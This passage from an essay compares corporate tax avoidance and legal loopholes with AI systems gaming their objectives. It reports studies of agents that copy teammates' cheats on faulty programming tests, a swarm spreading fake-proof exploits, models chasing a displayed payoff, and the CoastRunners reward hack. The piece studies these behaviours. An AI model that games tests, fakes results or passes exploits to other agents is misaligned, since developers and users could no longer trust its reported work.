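Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. When Vaid kept the cheat the same but changed its label to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

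Vaid offers two explanations. The record may act as permission, just as American tobacco manufacturers could take years of inaction by Congress as approval. Or it may supply a method, as new tax staff seem to do for the companies that hire them. The drop after the reversed acceptance supports the first explanation. The second helps explain why so many agents copied a cheat marked as rejected.

Cheating carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

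Objections reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after a second warning. But in another experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

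Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. It's harder to show that cheating spreads outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that passed exploits to one another on a message board, and points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Companies that share directors pose the same problem, since they may have been alike before they shared directors.

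### Firms and AI systems compared

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, argued that corporations are already intelligent agents living among us. If so, a century of tax avoidance might tell us what to expect of AI. The comparison holds better on some points than others:

| | Firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What they optimize | Profit, a reported tax rate, or somebody's bonus | During training, a score that the developers chose |
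| How they search | Staff and advisers compare a few options | Training samples huge numbers of attempts; a working agent can also reason about its options |
| How fast they adapt | Weeks to years | Sometimes minutes |
| Who can inspect them | Auditors and courts, mostly after the event | Developers, who can repeat a run with one thing changed |
| What restrains them | Penalties, reputation and staff who object | Training, monitoring and sometimes other agents |

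Developers can't tell from the score alone what a trained model will pursue. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models that could see a running measure of their own payoff, such as a balance. The models learned to chase the displayed number and sacrificed the real task to do it, even in kinds of task they hadn't trained on. A listed company that gives up cash to improve the tax rate in its annual report would be doing something similar. Che and Wu could test for this by putting the displayed payoff in conflict with the task, whereas economists have to wait for a tax rule that happens to make firms choose between cash and a better reported rate.

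AI systems and firms also differ in speed. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which AI agents had genuinely solved 37 mathematical problems when one agent found a way to get fake proofs accepted. The exploit spread through a shared library and helped the agents clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. Advisers needed a few weeks to describe a replacement for the Double Irish, and their clients took longer to set it up.

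Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Vaid trained a detector on the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to recognize a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0, for working alone, to 1, for being told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the result only hints at a difference. Researchers can't measure a board of directors this way, and their best substitute is emails that someone leaks or a Senate committee demands.

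The analogy between firms and AI systems is weakest on restraint. A company that goes too far may lose customers or pay a fine, and its staff may refuse to sign, whereas a model has no customers and its developer bears the penalty. Still, AI agents sometimes do something like refusing. In the DeepMind swarm, about 24% of the agents audited fake proofs, warned others, boycotted or complained. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. Similarly, the KPMG reviewer's doubts delayed BLIPS for months but didn't prevent its sale.

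Yudkowsky's caution against treating law-abiding people as a model for algorithms also applies to firms. People usually know what a rule is for, and some care about that purpose. A company may stay within the spirit of a tax law because its finance director would be ashamed not to, and an AI system may have no equivalent motive. So firms that respect the spirit of a law are poor evidence that AI systems will.

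Firms also have limited abilities. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a corporation outperforms any individual on mental work it can divide among many employees, but is at best about as good as a very able person on other mental work. The search for gaps in tax treaties is easy to divide, so companies probably look more like powerful optimizers in tax than they usually do. Even so, small American firms failed to claim refunds the law offered them, which a much more capable system might not miss.

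Google's run suggests that reported behaviour can drift away from real behaviour without any plan to deceive, if behaviour that escapes the penalty becomes more common. This makes Behn and colleagues' innocent explanation for the banks more believable, in which loan officers drifted towards borrowers whose risk the model happened to understate. A persistent gap between a firm's reports and reality is therefore weaker evidence of a company-wide goal than it looks.

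### Misspecified laws

*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, begins its discussion of legal drafting with an AI example. Researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners, but they rewarded it for points because points were easier to measure. The program drove in tight circles collecting the same bonuses, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

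AI researchers distinguish what designers want a system to do, what they write down, and what the system ends up doing. The lawyers match these to a law's purpose, its text, and its effects once officials and courts have applied it. A rule is misspecified if it relies on a stand-in for its purpose, such as a weight, a date or a defined term, that does not reliably track that purpose.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned a missile that would come down before completing a circuit of the Earth, so it would never legally be in orbit. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ban that covered such missiles.

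In October 2022 the United States required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the limits and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. Like Subaru's raised Outback, these were real products, physically changed because of the law. A year later the government extended the controls to the new chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company again redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

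Some of the lawyers' other cases involve no adaptation. A 1992 American law made buyers of digital recorders pay royalties to the music industry, but its definition of a recording left out anything stored on a computer drive. A court then held that an early MP3 player, which copied music from computers, fell outside the law. The lawyers blame Congress for betting on digital tape, and nothing in their account suggests that the manufacturer designed the player to escape the royalty. The concept is useful for drafting laws because it covers both kinds of failure, but this also means that a long list of misspecified laws wouldn't show that firms pursue goals. Only cases like Nvidia's, where the firm adapted to the rule, are relevant to that question.

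The lawyers recommend using fewer stand-ins, writing the purpose into the law, reviewing whether the law works and updating it quickly. The Treasury's campaign against inversions supports quick updates. The lawyers concede there is little evidence either way on purpose clauses. A lender did lose in court under Ohio's clause against evading its loan limit, but only three years after the loan.

Their list of remedies leaves out the one that has worked best against tax avoidance, which is to shrink the reward for getting around the rule. They also don't discuss Yudkowsky's preferred remedy for AI, which is to permit only approved actions instead of forbidding bad ones. The FDA's authorization rule for new tobacco products worked that way, and Puff Bar's owners got around it by switching to nicotine made without tobacco, so a rule of this kind still needs to define what it covers.

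### AI that looks for loopholes

AI may soon do more of the searching for loopholes for firms. Liu, Mou and colleagues trained models that rediscovered loopholes authorities had already closed. This is weaker evidence than finding an open loophole would be, because the models may have learned about the closed ones from their pretraining text.

Cheaper search would matter most to mid-sized firms. In the earlier example with set-up costs, the firm with $60 million of profit stopped shifting because its second route would have gained it $4.5 million a year but cost $5 million. If an AI tool cut that cost to $4 million, the firm would shift all its profit again. It would then pass the perturbation test it had failed, even though its goal had not changed.

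Tax authorities use AI too. The US Internal Revenue Service said in September 2023 that it had used AI to help choose 75 very large partnerships to audit. Finding more suspicious returns won't necessarily raise more tax. Chile's multinationals paid no more tax even after audits of their internal prices multiplied.

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed a different use of AI, in which the government would build software to find tax-saving strategies in the law before firms do, so that it could close the gaps early. Legislators could run a bill through the software before voting on it. But companies could run the same software on the law for years after it passed, with newer models each time.
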